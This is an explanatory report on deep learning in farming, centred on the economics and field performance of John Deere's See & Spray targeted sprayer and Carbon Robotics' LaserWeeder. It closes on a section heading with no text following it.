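# Deep learning on farms: commercial readiness, adoption, and effects on labour, yields and food security

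## What does deep learning do on a farm, and when is a tool ready for use?

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples rather than written rules. To build a program that recognises weeds, engineers collect thousands or millions of pictures in which people have marked the weeds, then adjust the program until its output matches the marks. Several makers of farm machinery now sell sprayers that use deep learning to pick out weeds among young crops. Forecasters use it to predict rain, dairy farmers to monitor cows, and advisory services to answer farmers' questions by phone. Large growers of row crops (field crops such as maize, soybeans and wheat) can add cameras to a sprayer they already own. Growers of specialty crops, such as fruit, vegetables and nuts, often need a machine that can handle one plant at a time. Smallholders, who usually work plots of under two hectares, mostly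 with family labour, are more likely to encounter deep learning on a phone.

The program is a neural network, which does simple arithmetic in many layers; "deep" refers to the number of layers. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, combines the results and passes them on. The last layer produces a probability, such as 0.30 that a patch of green is a weed. If a person has labelled that patch as a weed, the training software calculates a penalty, commonly −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.30 gives a penalty of 1.20, while 0.90 would give 0.11. The software then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the penalty, adjusts each weight a little in that direction, and repeats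 the process with more pictures. After many rounds, and without anyone writing a rule about leaves, the early layers respond to edges and colours and the later ones to whole leaves.

On farms, such networks do three jobs: seeing, predicting and advising. *AI in Agriculture* (Nawaz, Zaheer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 studies, separates seeing into three levels of detail. A network can label a whole picture (healthy leaf or diseased leaf), draw a box around each weed or apple, or trace a plant's outline pixel by pixel. For predicting, networks learn from examples that pair past conditions with what followed, such as satellite images of a field with the weight of grain harvested from it, or one day's weather with the next day's. Generative AI, meaning deep-learning systems that write text or make images, does the advising. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose networks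 learn by predicting the next word in very large bodies of text.

A farmer can check a sprayer's work by walking the rows a few days later, but bad advice on sowing dates may not show until harvest, when a dry month or a poor batch of seed would explain the result just as well. This is one reason the evidence on seeing is much stronger than the evidence on the other two jobs.

### From camera to nozzle

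Weed control shows the whole sequence most clearly. Broadcast spraying, the ordinary method, covers the entire field at an even rate, while targeted spraying treats only the places where a camera system detects weeds. The best-known targeted sprayer is See & Spray, from the American machinery maker John Deere. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Uses Machine Vision and Machine Learning to Automate Agriculture* describes 36 cameras spaced a metre apart along a 120-foot (37-metre) boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles. Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology designed the system, trained its networks on millions of images, and regularly adds newly labelled ones.

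Each camera photographs a strip of ground, and a computer on the sprayer runs the picture through the network without an internet link. According to *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025), the network gives every pixel a probability of being weed, crop or neither, and a cut-off called the decision threshold turns that probability into a yes or a no. The software then works out where the weed lies and opens any nozzle whose droplets can reach it. All this has to happen fast. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Sense and Act Tech for Precision Spray* (2025) puts the imaging step at 30 milliseconds, during which a sprayer moving at 15 miles (24 kilometres) an hour covers 20 centimetres.

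Some camera sprayers do not use deep learning. Sprayers 101's *John Deere See & Spray Select* describes a 2021 Deere model that uses a simple colour camera and sprays any spot of green as a plant. That works before sowing or after harvest, when every green thing in the field is unwanted. Once the crop is up, it is green too, so colour alone cannot distinguish it from the weeds.

### Missed weeds and false alarms

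Suppose a field contains 1,000 weeds, and a system finds 950 of them but also marks 100 crop plants as weeds. Its recall, the share of weeds it finds, is 95 per cent. Its precision, the share of plants marked as weeds that are weeds, is about 90 per cent (950 of 1,050). A single "accuracy" figure in a brochure can hide either the 50 missed weeds or the 100 false alarms.

Precision also depends on how many weeds are in the field. In a cleaner stretch with only 100 weeds and the same number of crop plants, the same machine finds 95 of the weeds and still marks 100 crop plants as weeds. Fewer than half of the plants it marks are now weeds, even though the software hasn't changed.

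A missed weed takes water, light and nutrients from the crop, and it may grow too big for the next spray to kill. Farmers generally wait about two weeks between sprays. According to research reviewed by Avent and colleagues, young Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that has evolved resistance to many herbicides, can grow up to 29 centimetres in a week, and herbicide is likely to control weeds poorly once they pass 8 centimetres. Weeds that survive then set seed. In *Precision Agriculture Research Measures Effectiveness of See & Spray Technology*, Lovett (2025) reports on a three-year soybean trial in Arkansas for the university that ran it. The pigweed population rose by 280 per cent a year when the sprayer ran at its least sensitive setting, while control at the most sensitive setting was generally comparable to broadcast spraying.

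The harm from a false alarm depends on the tool. Many American maize, soybean and cotton varieties tolerate the herbicide, so a crop plant sprayed by mistake usually survives and the farmer only wastes some chemical. With a blade, a laser or a herbicide that the crop cannot tolerate, the same mistake kills or injures a plant the farmer meant to sell. A lettuce grower should therefore demand far higher precision than a soybean grower.

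Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Avent and colleagues measured this in 2022 in maize, cotton and soybean plots across five American states. They staked 7,971 weeds, added blue dye to the spray tank, and checked each plant for dye after the sprayer had passed. For pigweeds 2.5 centimetres tall and wide, growing between soybean rows, their model estimates a 91.1 per cent chance of treatment at the highest sensitivity, 73.3 per cent at the medium setting and 53.2 per cent at the lowest. Three of the twelve authors worked for Blue River, which, if anything, makes the poor result at the lowest setting more credible. The farmer chooses a setting on a scale from lowest to highest, but the screen doesn't show what size of weed each setting is likely to catch.

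### Why a high test score is not readiness

Developers usually test a network on pictures they held back from training. Those pictures tend to come from the same fields, cameras and weeks as the rest, so the test is more like the training conditions than a new season. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained a popular type of fast detector on each of seven public collections of weed photographs, then tested it on its own collection and on the others. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the detector finds weeds and draws tight boxes around them, the average score was 0.603 on its own collection and 0.148 on the others.

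That fall probably overstates what a buyer of a commercial sprayer would see. The public collections hold between 905 and 5,648 pictures each, while Blue River has millions. The teams behind the collections also drew their boxes by different conventions, which lowers the score even when the detector has found the plant. Transfer was much better between collections with similar weeds. Pooling all seven collections did not solve the problem, though, and the pooled model reached only 0.32 on pictures that a robot took in maize and bean fields. An excellent score from one research farm is therefore weak evidence that a start-up's tool will work on another farm, even a nearby one.

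Disease recognition has the same weakness. Nawaz and colleagues list one method that was 99.92 per cent accurate on PlantVillage, a collection of photos of single leaves against plain backgrounds, but 75.72 per cent accurate on PlantDoc, whose photos are closer to what a farmer would take with a phone.

Even a detector that was equally accurate everywhere would be only part of a weeding machine. *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture*, a 2021 paper, proposed also judging detectors by the share of weeds the resulting spray would cover, the area sprayed and the speed of the software. Avent and colleagues note that wide spray patterns probably hit some weeds the cameras missed, because the nozzle had already opened for a detected weed nearby. A machine can also locate a weed correctly and fail to kill it. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific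 Weed Management* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists soil conditions, growth stage and deep perennial roots among the factors that affect whether the weed dies.

Sometimes the system cannot work at all. Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* reports a 2023 trial in which the sprayer went back to broadcast spraying once maize leaves had begun to hide the gaps between the rows. Testing on stored pictures would not have revealed this problem.

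### Four levels of readiness

Engineers often grade technology on the nine-step Technology Readiness Levels scale, which *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) summarises as running from basic research to a system proven in its operating environment. The scale ends too early for a farmer, because a proven machine can still be unaffordable or have no mechanic within 300 kilometres. Four coarser levels, the highest of which requires commercial evidence, are more useful here.

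| Level | Evidence that puts a tool there | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | Scores on stored images or past records; a prototype | Whether it works outdoors in an ordinary season |
| In field trials | Results from working fields, side by side with the usual method | Price, repairs, results without the developers present |
| Sold to some farms | A public price, paying customers, a service team, some independent trials | Whether the buyers keep it |
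| Sold and used at scale | Repeat purchases over several seasons and regions, independent trials that agree, dependable local service | Whether it pays on a particular farm |

Repeat purchases deserve the most weight in judging whether a tool is ready, because the buyer has already used it for a season. A first sale may reflect a good demonstration or a government grant. Independent trials matter because a maker testing its own machine can choose the fields, settings and year. Service matters because a spraying window may last only days, so a sprayer that waits a week for a part can miss it, however high its detection rate. A price counts as evidence only if it covers the maker's costs, since pilot schemes may charge little or nothing. Free phone services have no sales to judge by, so the test is whether farmers keep using them and whether someone will keep funding them.

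*Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) describes a prototype for rice paddies that is clearly still at the research stage, and the paper presents it as work in progress. Its small detector scored zero on weeds in the standard test, largely because weeds spanned only a few pixels in its low-resolution images. See & Spray is much further along. John Deere (2025) says customers used it on more than five million acres (two million hectares) in 2025, and the company publishes a per-acre fee. That is a large area, but the figure is the seller's own, and it does not show how many farms tried the machine once and how many used it again.

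### The partial budget

Price matters only against what the tool brings in. Farm advisers settle this with a partial budget, a comparison of only those costs and revenues that change when a farmer adopts something:

*change in profit = (added revenue + saved costs) − (lost revenue + added costs)*

A targeted sprayer saves the farmer money on herbicide, but the camera system and its fees add costs, and surviving weeds reduce yield and therefore revenue. Detection errors affect the result in both directions, since false alarms waste herbicide and missed weeds lower the harvest. Whether the savings exceed the added costs and lost revenue has to be tested in trials.

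A partial budget counts a machine's yearly cost rather than its full purchase price. *Partial Budgeting for Agricultural Businesses*, from Penn State Extension, the university's advisory service for farmers, gives the example of a $50,000 machine that is sold for $5,000 after ten years. Depreciation is $4,500 a year. Interest, repairs and insurance, charged on the machine's average value of $27,500, add $1,925, $550 and $825, bringing the total to $7,800 a year. That is $15.60 a hectare on 500 hectares and $156 a hectare on 50. Much of the difference between large and small farms in what follows comes from spreading the same yearly cost over different areas.

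Penn State Extension also distinguishes "hard" numbers, such as a quoted fee, from "soft" ones, such as next year's yield loss, and recommends running the budget with best and worst cases for the soft ones. Bernhardt explains in *Partial Budgeting* that a cash analysis leaves out depreciation and unpaid work, such as family labour, while a full economic analysis includes them. A milking robot that saves a farmer two unpaid hours in the parlour every morning can therefore look like a loss in a cash analysis and a gain in an economic one.

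### Older tools without deep learning

Adoption surveys usually count precision agriculture, which is any practice that varies treatment within a field or herd on the basis of measurements. Much of it is older than deep learning and does not use it. Satellite guidance steers a tractor along a stored line. Yield monitors record how much grain comes off each part of a field, soil maps show how the ground differs, and variable-rate spreaders follow such maps to put more fertiliser in some places than others. *More than 50% Use Precision Technology in Top Row-Crop States* reports a US Department of Agriculture survey that put all of these in one category with scouting drones, electronic animal tags and robotic milking. The survey's figure of 27 per cent of American farms in 2023 therefore does not show how many use deep learning.

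### Food security

A partial budget covers only the farm, but hunger also depends on what happens beyond it. *An Introduction to the Basic Concepts of Food Security*, from the United Nations' food and agriculture agency (FAO), gives the 1996 World Food Summit's definition of food security, which is that everyone can at all times obtain enough safe and nutritious food for an active, healthy life. FAO divides food security into four parts. Availability is the supply of food from harvests, stocks and trade. Access is whether households can reach and afford that food. Use is what the body gains from it, which depends on diet, food preparation and care as well as quantity. Stability is whether the other three hold through droughts, price rises and lost jobs. All four have to hold at once, so a larger harvest can leave people hungry if they have no money to buy it.

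## Does camera-guided spraying pay for itself?

Targeted spraying is the easiest farm use of deep learning to assess with a partial budget, because the herbicide, the sprayer and the maker's fee all have published prices. On an average American soybean field, the cheaper version of John Deere's See & Spray breaks even when herbicide costs about $11 an acre (0.4 hectares). At $20 an acre, it leaves the farmer about $5 an acre better off. Two findings could change that result substantially. Deere-funded trials found higher soybean yields, worth perhaps four times the net saving on herbicide, while the three-year Arkansas trial found that the setting that saves the most herbicide leaves weeds that cost money later.

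### What the driver can adjust

John Deere says the cameras scan more than 2,500 square feet (230 square metres) of ground a second at 15 miles (24 kilometres) an hour. How much of that ground the sprayer treats depends partly on the weeds and partly on the driver, who can adjust the buffer as well as the sensitivity. The buffer setting controls how many nozzles open around each weed and how long they stay open. Small buffers save the most herbicide and larger ones give better coverage, according to *Opportunity Costs to Consider when Adopting See & Spray Technology*, a fact sheet for Arkansas farmers by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues. Narrower nozzles can reduce the area sprayed by a quarter.

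The saving can disappear altogether if the boom rides too low or the driver goes too fast or too slowly, because the machine then falls back to broadcast spraying. If the boom rides too high, more nozzles open than the weeds require. Because the number of open nozzles changes from moment to moment, Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) recommends a boom that keeps the herbicide circulating, so that coverage stays even.

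The number of tanks matters more than any of these settings. Row-crop farmers use two kinds of herbicide during the season. One kills weeds that are already up, and cameras can target it. The other, called a residual, stays in the soil and kills seedlings as they sprout, so it has to go on ground where no weeds are visible yet. See & Spray Ultimate has two tanks and can broadcast the residual while it targets the visible weeds. See & Spray Premium has one tank, so its owner can drive over the field twice, or mix both herbicides and target the mixture, which leaves much of the soil with no residual. Researchers quoted in the Soybean Research & Information Network's *Smart Spray Technology for Weed Management Gets a Closer Look* found that the technology fits best when the farmer broadcasts a residual and uses the cameras to target the weeds that still come up.

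In Arkansas, Premium is more popular than Ultimate because it is cheaper. Farmers can also add it to some existing Deere sprayers for $25,000 to $100,000, while Ultimate comes only as a complete machine. For its 2027 models, Deere has merged the two versions into one system, See & Spray Gen 2, which buyers can order with one tank or two. The Arkansas cost figures come from the older machines. John Deere (2026) says Gen 2 runs at up to 16 miles an hour and also works in wheat, barley and canola. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) describes one camera mode that applies more fungicide where the crop is thicker and another that maps weeds during broadcast spraying.

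### Deere's figures for savings

John Deere's *See & Spray Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) reported savings on more than one million acres. In 2025, a season Deere describes as wet and weedy, the area passed five million acres and the average saving fell to nearly 50 per cent. Deere also reports that customers saved nearly 31 million gallons (117 million litres) of herbicide mix that year, but most of such a mix is water, so the percentage is more useful. The percentage covers only non-residual herbicide, so a farmer who also broadcasts a residual, as the researchers recommend, cuts the whole herbicide bill by less than half.

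The latest figures come from Deere & Co.'s *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August. Deanna Kovar, who runs the company's farm machinery division, said that customers were using See & Spray on significantly more acres than the year before and saving more than 50 per cent of their herbicide. About a third of the North American sprayers then on order included the system, though that share is little guide to how many sprayers already on farms have it. Kovar expected the share that leaves the factory with it to nearly double. It was a bad year for machinery, and on the same call Deere forecast that industry sales of large farm equipment in the United States and Canada would fall by 15 to 20 per cent in 2026.

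Deere gave the Arkansas team more detailed records of about 16,000 fields that customers sprayed between March 2023 and January 2025. The machines covered 1.26 million acres and sprayed 524,000 of them, or 42 per cent. The average soybean field had 46.1 per cent of its area sprayed, and half of the soybean fields fell between 25 and 66 per cent. Deere sells the machines, but the data come from ordinary customers' fields rather than demonstration plots, and the averages are no more favourable than those in its press releases.

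### Working out the break-even

Deere charges a fee of $5 for each acre of growing crop that the machine leaves unsprayed, or $1 in a fallow field. The net gain per acre is then

*net gain = (1 − s)(h − f) − c*

where *s* is the share of the field sprayed, *h* the cost per acre of the herbicide, *f* the fee and *c* the extra cost per acre of owning and running the dearer, slower machine. On each unsprayed acre the farmer keeps *h* and pays *f*. The cost *c* applies to every acre, whether the nozzles open or not.

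We can infer *c* from the Arkansas fact sheet's table of gains at different herbicide prices. When herbicide costs $5 an acre, the saving and the fee cancel out, leaving only *c*, a loss of $3.07 for Premium and $5.84 for Ultimate. Avent and colleagues assumed that an ordinary sprayer costs $650,000 and runs at 18 miles an hour, a Premium costs $750,000 and runs at 12, and an Ultimate costs $900,000 and runs at 15.

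On soybeans with $20 an acre of herbicide, Premium gains about $5 an acre (0.539 × $15 − $3.07). It breaks even when herbicide costs just under $11 an acre (*h* = *f* + *c*/(1 − *s*) = $5 + $3.07/0.539). Ultimate breaks even at almost $16 and gains a little over $2 at $20. Lovett puts the average cost of herbicide sprayed on growing soybeans in Arkansas at $20 an acre, so both machines pay for themselves there on average, though Ultimate does so only narrowly. The result for any one field depends heavily on how weedy it is, because weediness changes *s*.

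| Share of soybean field sprayed | Premium: herbicide cost at break-even | Premium: gain at $20 of herbicide | Ultimate: herbicide cost at break-even | Ultimate: gain at $20 of herbicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $9.09 | $8.18 | $12.79 | $5.41 |
| 46.1% (average) | $10.70 | $5.02 | $15.83 | $2.25 |
| 66% | $14.03 | $2.03 | $22.18 | −$0.74 |
| 90% | $35.70 | −$1.57 | $63.40 | −$4.34 |

*Dollars per acre, calculated with the formula above, a $5 fee and the machine costs implied by the Arkansas table.*

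The comparison leaves out the benefit of Ultimate's second tank, which lets a farmer broadcast a residual and target visible weeds in one pass. A Premium owner has to drive the field twice to do both. In the field trial described below, the Arkansas team put the cost of a broadcast pass, without the herbicide, at $17.30 a hectare, or $7 an acre. Ultimate costs only $2.77 an acre more than Premium to run, so it is probably cheaper for a farmer who follows the advice on residuals during the growing season, even though it looks worse in the table.

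Under Deere's Application Savings Guarantee, introduced in 2025, a farmer who saves nothing pays no fee but still has to pay for the equipment. At $10 of herbicide on an average soybean field, the farmer saves $5.39 an acre, pays Deere $2.70, and still ends up 38 cents an acre worse off because of the equipment cost, *c*. For 2026 Deere added an unlimited annual licence for heavy users. Extra acres carry no extra fee, so the licence becomes better value the more a farmer sprays.

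Much of *c* comes from driving speed. In the trial's cost figures, a $40,000 upgrade adds about $2.08 an acre to the cost of running a sprayer. About 75 cents of that is for the equipment, and the rest comes from driving at 12 miles an hour instead of 15, because a slower sprayer covers less ground for the same yearly cost. Deere has since raised Premium's top speed to 15 miles an hour, which should remove most of the speed penalty for farmers who normally drive at about that speed.

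### How many acres until the machine has paid for itself?

The fact sheet also puts the break-even area at 13,400 to 20,400 acres for Premium and 53,300 to 117,000 acres for Ultimate when herbicide costs $20 an acre. These figures are too high because they count the machine's price twice. Each is the price gap over an ordinary sprayer ($100,000 or $250,000) divided by a gain per acre from the table, and the table has already subtracted the more expensive machine's cost from that gain.

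Leaving machine cost out of the gain per acre gives a lower limit on the acreage needed to break even. On soybeans, Premium saves $8.09 an acre in herbicide after the fee, so it recovers its extra $100,000 cost after about 12,400 acres, compared with 20,200 by the sheet's method. For Ultimate, the figures are 30,900 and 114,000 acres. The true figures lie in between, since slower driving does cost something. A farm that sprays 2,000 acres twice a year would recover the extra cost of a Premium in roughly three to five years, which is a reasonable life for a sprayer, and that of an Ultimate in at least eight years.

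Lovett reports a far shorter payback from the same university: 819 acres for a $25,000 upgrade and 2,460 acres for a $75,000 one. Much of the gap arises because those figures assume that the farmer already owns a suitable Deere sprayer. They also divide the upgrade price by the saving over a whole season with two sprayings, $30.49 an acre, and are based on an expensive herbicide programme. Broadcasting it cost $227.22 a hectare in the published trial, or about $92 an acre for the two passes. Subtracting $7 a pass for running the sprayer leaves about $39 of herbicide a pass, roughly twice the $20 in the fact sheet's example. The payback could therefore be 819 acres for one farmer and 15,000 for another.

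### The weeds that get away

The trial behind those savings ran from 2022 to 2024 at a research station in Keiser, Arkansas. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*, compared broadcast spraying with See & Spray at its highest and lowest sensitivity, using six soybean plots for each treatment. Every plot received a broadcast residual herbicide at planting and two sprayings during the season. The team used a small tractor-mounted version of the sprayer, with detection software matching what customers had each year. They used blue dye to count missed weeds, as in the 2022 trial across five states. To measure weed seeds in the soil, they took samples before the first season and after the last, spread them in greenhouse trays and counted the seedlings that emerged. Blue River and the farmer-funded United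 Soybean Board paid for the work.

Camera-guided spraying cut herbicide use by 43 to 59 per cent, depending on the sensitivity setting and the pass. Over the season, it cost $57 an acre at the highest sensitivity and $48 at the lowest, compared with $92 for broadcast spraying. Almost all of the $9 difference between the settings came from the first pass of the year, when the lowest setting treated 41 per cent of the ground and the highest treated 58 per cent. On the second pass, they treated about the same area.

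On the plots sprayed at the lowest sensitivity, however, weed density rose from 867 plants a hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third, an average rise of 262 per cent a year. There was no statistically clear increase under broadcasting or the highest setting. At harvest the lowest setting had left 1,380 seed-bearing pigweeds a hectare, compared with 343 under the highest setting and 268 under broadcasting. Lovett's earlier release also applied its figure of 280 per cent a year to the seeds in the soil, but the paper gives a rise of 198 per cent, roughly a tripling, over the whole three years.

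Missed weeds cost a farmer little at first but more later. Small pigweeds missed at the lowest sensitivity setting had 11 to 21 days to grow too large for the second spraying to kill, and the seeds of any survivors come up the next spring and in later years. Targeting the residual herbicide made this worse, because nothing stopped new seedlings where the nozzles stayed shut. At the second spraying, the low-sensitivity plots had 4,310 new weeds a hectare, excluding those missed the first time, compared with 840 on the broadcast plots. The same weed scientists still recommend broadcasting the residual, so a farmer who takes their advice will save less than the trial did.

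None of this shows up in a single-season budget, where a missed weed counts as herbicide saved. If surviving weeds force one extra spraying in a later year, at $20 for the herbicide and $7 for the pass, that cancels three seasons of the $9 advantage that the lowest setting has over the highest. More weeds also mean spraying a larger share of the field, which reduces the saving. The costliest outcome is resistance. Surviving weeds pass on whatever helped them survive the herbicide, and Avent and colleagues cite an Arkansas pigweed population that already resists seven groups of herbicides. Farmers who lose a herbicide usually have to replace it with a more expensive one, or turn to hoeing crews or newer tools such as lasers.

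Norsworthy, who led the trial, told Lovett that the high-sensitivity setting is best in most situations. On the Arkansas figures, following that advice costs a farmer $9 an acre in the first year, which looks worthwhile. The advice is easy to ignore, because farmers see the saving from a lower setting on the screen the same day but don't see the extra weeds until the following summer. The weed maps in Deere's newest sprayers could help farmers notice the increase in weeds, although the maps only show weeds that the sprayer's cameras detect.

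These numbers may not apply everywhere. The trial used small plots at one irrigated site, and the residual herbicide the team broadcast at planting controlled pigweed unusually well. A weaker one would leave more weeds to spray. Pigweed seed also spreads, so some weeds on the better plots may have come from badly sprayed neighbouring plots. If so, the true difference between the settings is larger than the trial measured.

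### Does it raise yields?

Herbicide can set back even a crop that tolerates it, because the plant spends energy breaking the chemical down, so spraying less of the field should spare some of the crop. John Deere commissioned universities and other outside researchers to test this on soybeans in seven states. They found an average gain of 2 bushels an acre (about 130 kilograms a hectare) over spraying the whole field, and the largest gain was 4.8 bushels. Beck's Hybrids, an American seed company, found gains of 3.3 to 4.2 bushels an acre in its own 2024 trial, as reported in The Messenger's *John Deere* (2025).

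At $10 a bushel, a yield gain of 2 bushels an acre is worth $20 an acre, compared with $5 after costs from the herbicide saving on an average field with Premium. If the yield gain is real and lasting, it outweighs everything else in the budget, and Ultimate is comfortably profitable too. A farmer therefore needs to know how reliable the yield estimate is.

The Arkansas trial gives partial support. Yields averaged 4,220 kilograms a hectare under broadcasting, 4,350 at the sprayer's highest sensitivity and 4,480 at its lowest, or about 1.9 and 3.9 bushels an acre more than broadcasting. Avent and colleagues report a clear difference from broadcasting only at the lowest setting, and they call it difficult to explain. The plots with the most surviving weeds yielded the most soybeans. Less herbicide on the crop may explain this, but the two settings sprayed different areas only in the first pass,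 so any benefit would have to arise early in the season. Arkansas is also one of the seven states in Deere's programme, so the two results may not be independent.

Beck's ran another soybean trial in 2025, on fields with moderate to heavy weeds. According to a machinery dealer's summary, Koenig Equipment's *Soybean Targeted Spray Technology Study* (2025), the sprayers treated 90 to 91 per cent of the ground and yields were similar to those from broadcasting. See & Spray Premium saved $2.21 an acre on herbicide and, with the value of the small yield difference added, returned $3.24 after the fee. A second targeting product, SmartScript Weeds, returned $4.64 even though its herbicide cost $1.56 an acre more than broadcasting.

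These returns are too small to mean much. About $1 of See & Spray's $3.24 comes from yield, equal to a tenth of a bushel an acre, which is far below what a field trial can reliably measure. The summary also leaves out the price of the machine. Subtracting the Arkansas figure of $3.07 an acre leaves a return of 17 cents. The lack of a yield gain makes sense if the gain comes from keeping herbicide off the crop, because a sprayer that treats nine-tenths of a field spares very little of it. Farmers whose fields have few weeds are the most likely to see 2 extra bushels, and they also save the most herbicide.

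The yield claim is therefore plausible but unsettled. Settling it would take trials, not funded by the manufacturer, that compare the same machine in targeted and broadcast modes over several years, at the high-sensitivity setting weed scientists recommend.

### Other systems and other conditions

Results from outside Arkansas agree better on weed control than on money. In Nebraska, a 2025 trial by Leise and colleagues, summarised by Avent and colleagues, tested a rival sprayer from the Israeli company Greeneye Technology in maize and found that it controlled at least 90 per cent of the Palmer amaranth. The Nebraska team also ran See & Spray in soybeans at its highest detection setting, where it controlled 92 per cent of the waterhemp, another pigweed, against 91 per cent for broadcasting. An earlier Arkansas trial at a medium setting likewise found no difference from broadcasting, with at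 least 94 per cent control after the first spraying. At a high enough setting, the cameras miss few weeds that matter in a single season. Problems appeared in the Keiser trial, which covered several seasons and included the lowest setting.

The saving also depends on timing. Once the crop's leaves force the sprayer to go back to spraying the whole field, as in Kansas State University's maize trial, it saves no herbicide, but the farmer still owns the more expensive machine. Deere's 2025 software update added a mode for weeds that stand above the crop. This helps with tall surviving weeds late in the season but cannot find small ones under the leaves.

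American regulators are beginning to require farmers to earn points for protecting endangered species before they may use certain herbicides, and spraying less of the field counts towards those points. The Arkansas fact sheet estimates from Deere's field records that a See & Spray user can expect at least two points 96 per cent of the time and four points 44 per cent of the time. The budget doesn't include this benefit, but it could be worth more than the saving on the chemical to a farm that would otherwise lose access to a herbicide.

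### Where it stands

See & Spray belongs on the top step of the four-step readiness scale, sold and used at scale, for maize, soybeans and cotton in the United States. It has been on sale for several seasons, dealers can fit it to existing machines, and trials agree that at the right setting it controls weeds about as well as broadcasting. The weakest part of the case is repeat use, which Deere's figures for acres and orders do not measure. But the system's share of orders nearly doubled in a poor year for farm incomes, which is hard to explain by good demonstrations alone. Daily (2026), in *John Deere anticipates ag machinery recovery in 2027*, reports that Deere's early orders for 2027 were running more than 10 per cent above the previous year's, so the number of new sprayers with the system should rise along with its share.

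Wheat, barley and canola rate one step lower, at "sold to some farms", because Deere opened the system to them only with its 2027 models and no one has yet published several seasons of results. Greeneye's sprayer also stays at that step, because one good trial in Nebraska is not enough to move it higher. The upgrade is a sound purchase for a soybean grower who already owns a suitable sprayer, spends $20 or more an acre on herbicide, has fairly clean fields and uses the high-sensitivity setting. It loses money where herbicide is cheap or fields are very weedy, unless the yield gain turns out to be real.

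## Which field robots are ready: weeders, driverless tractors or fruit pickers?

Weeding robots and John Deere's driverless tillage are on sale and in use on some farms. Apple pickers are still in trials. Strawberry and tomato pickers have paying customers, mostly in greenhouses and on raised beds, where the fruit is easy to see. None of these machines has reached the highest level of the readiness scale, as See & Spray has, partly because their mistakes do more harm than wasting a little herbicide. A laser can kill a lettuce, a tractor that drifts off its line in a vineyard can hit vines, and a rough gripper can bruise an apple that would have sold fresh.

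### How a laser weeder works

The American company Carbon Robotics makes the LaserWeeder, which a tractor pulls slowly over vegetable beds. It is 20 feet (6 metres) wide and carries 30 lasers that can fire every 50 milliseconds. Cameras photograph the ground, a neural network picks out the crop plants, and the lasers fire at the other plants. Each pulse heats a weed's growing point, the cluster of dividing cells that produces new leaves. A small seedling rarely survives losing it.

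Aiming a laser is harder than aiming a sprayer, whose droplets cover a patch of ground. According to *2D-to-3D Image Reconstruction in Agriculture*, the LaserWeeder takes less than 100 milliseconds to photograph a plant and fire, and locates the plant's centre to within 2 millimetres. At one to two miles an hour, it can travel 4 to 9 centimetres in that time. The software therefore has to correct the aim for the machine's movement, and Gao and colleagues call this correction a key requirement.

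### What two Californian farms paid

The fullest account of the costs is *Specialty Row Crop Farms Cut Weeding Costs by ~40% with Laser Weeding*, a 2024 case study by Western Growers, a growers' trade association. Two companies shared their figures after a year with the $1.2 million machine.

Braga Fresh ran two LaserWeeders on 4,700 acres (1,900 hectares) of organic baby leaves such as spinach and arugula, where it had no herbicide to use. Hand weeding had cost about $900 an acre, because a crew of 25 averaged 90 minutes an acre, or 37.5 hours of labour at about $24 an hour. Running the laser costs $268 an acre, including $102 for the machine, spread over five years. A smaller crew then removes the weeds it missed, at $282 an acre. The total is $550 an acre, 39 per cent less than hand weeding alone.

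The follow-up figure looks high, because Braga reports that a crew of 18 now needs only 12 to 15 minutes an acre, which would cost about $100 an acre at the same hourly rate. Either the crews go through more than once or the saving is larger than the case study shows.

Triangle Farms used one machine on 1,108 acres, less than half of Braga's area per machine, so the laser cost it $449 an acre. Its weeding bill across four organic crops still fell by 40 per cent, or $430,000 a year. The whole net saving came from 350 acres of oakleaf lettuce, which had cost $1,800 an acre to weed by hand. Savings of about $53,000 on spinach and arugula only offset the extra cost of romaine lettuce, which was $88.73 an acre more expensive to weed with the laser.

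The two farms' figures give the area a machine must weed each year to break even:

*break-even area = F ÷ (H − h − v)*

Here *F* is the yearly cost of owning the machine, including the tractor and the maker's service plan. The other three are costs per acre, where *H* is hand weeding without the laser, *h* is the hand weeding that remains with it, and *v* is fuel, operators and transport. *F* is about $369,000 at Braga and $353,000 at Triangle, and *v* is $111 at Braga and $130 at Triangle.

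| Organic crop | Hand weeding before | Hand weeding after the laser | Total with the laser | Break-even area, acres a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby leaves (Braga) | $900 | $282 | $550 | 730 |
| Oakleaf lettuce (Triangle) | $1,800 | $120 | $569 | 230 |
| Spinach (Triangle) | $1,000 | $135 | $584 | 480 |
| Arugula (Triangle) | $700 | $0 | $449 | 620 |
| Romaine (Triangle) | $500 | $140 | $589 | 1,540 |

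*Dollars per acre. The last column assumes that the machine weeds only that crop.*

The Western Growers case study leaves out interest. At 5 per cent on the machine's average value of $600,000, interest would add $30,000 a year and raise each break-even area by about 8 per cent. The study also writes the machine off over five years, although it gives the machine's working life as seven to ten. Spreading the price over that longer life would lower the break-even areas.

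Triangle had to pay most of the $449 whether or not it used the laser on romaine. Once it owned the machine, each acre of romaine added $130 in running costs and saved $360 of hand weeding, so using the laser cost less than leaving it parked. But the $449 figure does show that few farms should buy a laser weeder for romaine alone. Triangle found that two camera-guided cultivators, which weed with blades, were more cost-effective in that crop.

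### Thinning, timing and speed

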